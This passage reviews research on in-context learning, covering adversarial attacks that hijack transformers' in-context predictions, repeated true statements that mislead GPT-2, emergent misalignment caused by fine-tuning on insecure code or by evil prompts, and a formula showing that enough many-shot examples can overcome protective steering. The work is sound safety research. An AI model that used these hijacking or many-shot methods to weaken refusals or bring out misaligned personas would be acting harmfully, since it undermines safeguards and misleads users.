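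Anwar and colleagues used this idea to test GPT-2-style transformers, which have softmax attention and several layers, trained on the same regression task. Regardless of the number of layers, attacks computed for a gradient step made the models' predictions much worse but did not bring them close to the target. The researchers conclude that the models don't carry out a single gradient step. This doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent, since an attack designed for a step size of 0.1 would also miss its target on a model with a step size of 0.2, which would predict 30.

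The GPT-2-style models were still easy to hijack. When the researchers searched for attacks directly on an eight-layer model, changing the input of one example was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. When they changed only labels, they generally had to change several. The larger models therefore share the general weakness, but someone who knows only how to attack gradient descent can't control their answers.

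Attacks also didn't always carry over between models that differed only in their random seed. An attack on one model usually worked on another when both had three or six layers, but it often failed between larger models, even though these were about equally accurate on normal prompts. The larger models may have learned different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different settings. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish these explanations because the tests compare only outputs. They also acknowledge that linear regression is a very simple task.

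Extra training can also change robustness. Models trained on prompts with three altered inputs resisted attacks that altered seven, and they lost little accuracy on clean prompts. Adding the altered prompts only in a shorter final stage of training worked about as well as using them from the start.

### True statements that mislead

An attacker can mislead a model with true statements. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 models to complete a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport, and the models answered "tennis". The researchers then put copies of the true sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before the question. The smallest model, with 12 layers, switched to "basketball" after two copies, a 24-layer model after eight, and a 36-layer model after eleven. Deeper models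 were also more resistant on other tasks of this kind.

To explain this, Li and colleagues analyse linear transformers that sort inputs into two classes. The misleading examples have correct labels but lie on the boundary between the classes and have the opposite label to the query. The model takes one gradient step per layer, starting from a point that represents what it memorised in training, and the misleading examples pull it away from that point. Li and colleagues work out the best starting point and step sizes, and find that a deeper model uses finer steps, which the misleading examples disturb less. In their theory, robustness also depends on how many examples the training prompts contained.

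The GPT-2 results agree with this theory but are weak evidence for it. The deeper GPT-2 models are more robust, but they are also wider and have more weights, so depth may not be the reason.

Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from adding layers. The two results are compatible because one attacker searches for whatever numbers do the most damage, while the other can only repeat true statements. In the regression tests, longer prompts made models more robust when a fixed number of examples were altered, but not when a fixed share were.

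### Can bad examples in a prompt cause broad misalignment?

Steering can cause emergent misalignment, and so can fine-tuning on narrow bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and also by fine-tuning on incorrect advice in other domains. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

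A few examples of insecure code in a prompt don't seem to cause emergent misalignment. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, put insecure code in the prompt of GPT-4.1 and asked eight open questions often used to detect it. The prompted model's average alignment score was 94.2, compared with 87.8 for a version fine-tuned on insecure code, where higher is better. Nearly two thirds of that gap came from one question about the model's wish, on which the prompted model scored 98 and the fine-tuned model scored 66.

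This result comes from prompts with only a few examples, whereas fine-tuning uses thousands, so it may not hold for longer prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues which found that narrow examples in a prompt can produce broad misalignment after all. More generally, many harmful examples in a long prompt can weaken a model's refusals.

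Li, Dai and colleagues also tested whether prompting and fine-tuning make a model misbehave on the same questions. They gave four models 2,000 ordinary user prompts after one of three changes: fine-tuning on insecure code, a system prompt that told the model to be evil, or eight openly evil answers placed before the user's prompt. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for evil. They then used the original model's activations to measure how far each user prompt was from the insecure-code data. A negative correlation in the table means the model scored higher for evil on prompts closer to that data.

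| Change to the model | Average evil score | Average correlation with distance | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| System prompt to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 |

Only fine-tuning produced a consistent pattern of failures, so a developer who fine-tunes a model could first check prompts that resemble the training data. This advice doesn't apply to a model with a bad prompt.

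The comparison is less fair to prompting than it looks, because the eight evil answers had nothing to do with code. There is no obvious reason to expect distance from insecure code to predict where their influence would be strongest. A better test would put insecure code in the prompt too, or measure distance from the eight answers. The correlations also use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so they overstate how well distance predicts the response to any one prompt.

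Even between two fine-tuned models, a remedy for misalignment may not transfer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an Olmo model on bad medical advice, which made 4.5% of its answers misaligned. Removing a direction they had found in the model's own activations cut the rate to 1.3%. When they instead removed a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%.

### The same examples, prompted and trained

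Graham and colleagues' main experiments use data that looks harmless. They wrote a right-leaning and a left-leaning set of answers to 200 economics questions, both in dry, academic prose. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and compared it with the original model prompted with five examples from the same set. The prompt also told the original model to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, which favored prompting in the comparison.

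A judge model scored answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table shows the change from the original model's score. The last column averages that change over ten topics, including criminal justice, health and personal relationships.

| Examples | Method | New economics questions | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | Fine-tuning | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Right-leaning | Five in the prompt | −0.21 | −0.01 |
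| Left-leaning | Fine-tuning | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| Left-leaning | Five in the prompt | +0.17 | +0.15 |

On economics, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, the left-leaning prompt produced nearly three quarters of the fine-tuning shift, but the right-leaning prompt produced almost none. On criminal justice, the right-leaning prompt even moved the model slightly to the left. GPT-4.1 already leans left, which may be why five right-leaning examples had so little effect outside economics.

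Graham and colleagues suggest using a prompt as a quick preview of what fine-tuning will do. This can reveal problems early, but developers still have to test the fine-tuned model even if the preview reveals none. For example, the answers in their food-safety data were accurate but imitated the tone of a wellness magazine. Fine-tuning on them raised the model's score on similar questions by 0.48, on a scale from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous), while putting five examples in the prompt raised it by only 0.10. The fine-tuned model also became less likely to challenge users' dangerous delusions.

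In another test, Graham and colleagues used examples in which a model claims to be conscious. Chua and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on such examples and measured how often it expressed 20 related attitudes. The average was 31.5% after fine-tuning and 27.4% with ten examples in the prompt. But the prompted model expressed a wish for more power 87% of the time, compared with 51% for the fine-tuned model, and sadness at the end of a conversation 2% of the time, compared with 24%. Simply telling the model to pretend to be conscious raised the average to 82.3%.

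### Drawing conclusions from facts

Fine-tuning spread a political attitude further than prompting did, but prompting can be much better at getting a model to infer what a set of facts implies. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either as fine-tuning data or in its prompt (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). They put the whole training set in the prompt where they could, and one eighth of it for the largest sets.

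One set described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training data always gave the name before the description, such as the title of a film the person had directed. The test gave a description and asked the model to choose the right name from four. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it did worse than guessing and was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training.

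The gap was smaller for reversals with nonsense words, such as working out from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Prompting also did much better on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements. On a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the set supported the same answers. Prompting was still better overall, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the training data.

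Lampinen and colleagues closed most of these gaps by having a model write out the conclusions it could draw from the facts in its prompt, then adding those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat prompting. The original data had contained the necessary information, but ordinary fine-tuning had not made it usable.

These results seem to conflict with those on political attitudes about which method generalises further, but the experiments measure different things. An answer about glon follows logically from the training data, whereas an answer about taxes implies nothing about criminal justice. The amount of data also differs. Lampinen and colleagues put all or much of the training set in the prompt, while Graham and colleagues compared five examples with 200.

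Both kinds of generalisation could matter for a safety policy. Suppose a developer wants a model to send questions about a certain drug to a pharmacist. The model may be better at working out which questions the policy covers when the policy is in its prompt. A model fine-tuned on the same policy might miss some of those questions yet become more cautious about unrelated subjects. This is an extrapolation, because Lampinen and colleagues tested invented facts on a single model and did not test refusals.

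### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a formula that covers both prompting and steering. It starts from Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (how likely something seemed beforehand) with the evidence. In their account, examples in a prompt act as evidence that the model should show some trait, while a steering vector changes the prior. The two effects add up when written as the logarithm of the odds:

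ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

Here p is the probability that the model's answer matches the trait, m is the strength of steering, and N is the number of matching examples in the prompt. The constant b gives the odds with no examples and no steering, a gives the effect of steering, and γ gives the effect of examples. The constant α makes each additional example count for less than the one before.

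Suppose a is 2, b is −8, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the effect of the examples grows with the square root of their number.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% |

The probability barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off. The same steering vector raises it by about 0.2 percentage points on an empty prompt and by 38 points on one with 36 or 64 examples. A safety team that tested the vector only on short prompts would therefore underestimate its effect on long ones.

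Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the trait becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a · m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the example, N* is 64 without steering, 36 with m = 1, and 100 with m = −1, which steers against the trait. According to the formula, a protective steering vector makes an attacker use more examples but can't stop one who can fit them in the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' theorem implies something similar for a fixed safety instruction.

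Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions. Each set asked whether the model would say things that fit a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes life has no meaning. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength, and fitted the four constants for each persona. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For the crossover point N*, the correlation was 0.97.

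The formula did about as well on Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The larger Llama adopted the personas after fewer examples. The formula also worked for a sentiment task with swapped labels (0.96), and somewhat less well for traits the model already tended to show (0.87).

When steering is too strong, answers drift towards an even split between yes and no, even with 128 examples in the prompt. Steering worked only in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini.

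The formula also describes only outputs. Prompting and steering can have the same effect on a yes/no answer while changing the model's activations in different ways. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that popular steering methods are incompatible with what prompting does inside a model. A steering method trained to imitate prompts by varying its strength at each position in the text beat constant-strength steering and performed nearly as well as prompting or better, although the tests covered single instructions and not full system prompts.

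The high correlations are good evidence that the formula captures the overall shape of the curves, but they don't show how well it predicts rare behaviour. The formula was fitted to averages over 100 randomly sampled prompts, and most of the variation it explains is between probabilities near zero and near one. In the example above, predicting 0.03% when the true rate was 0.25% would hardly affect the correlation, even though the harm would be about eight times as common as predicted.
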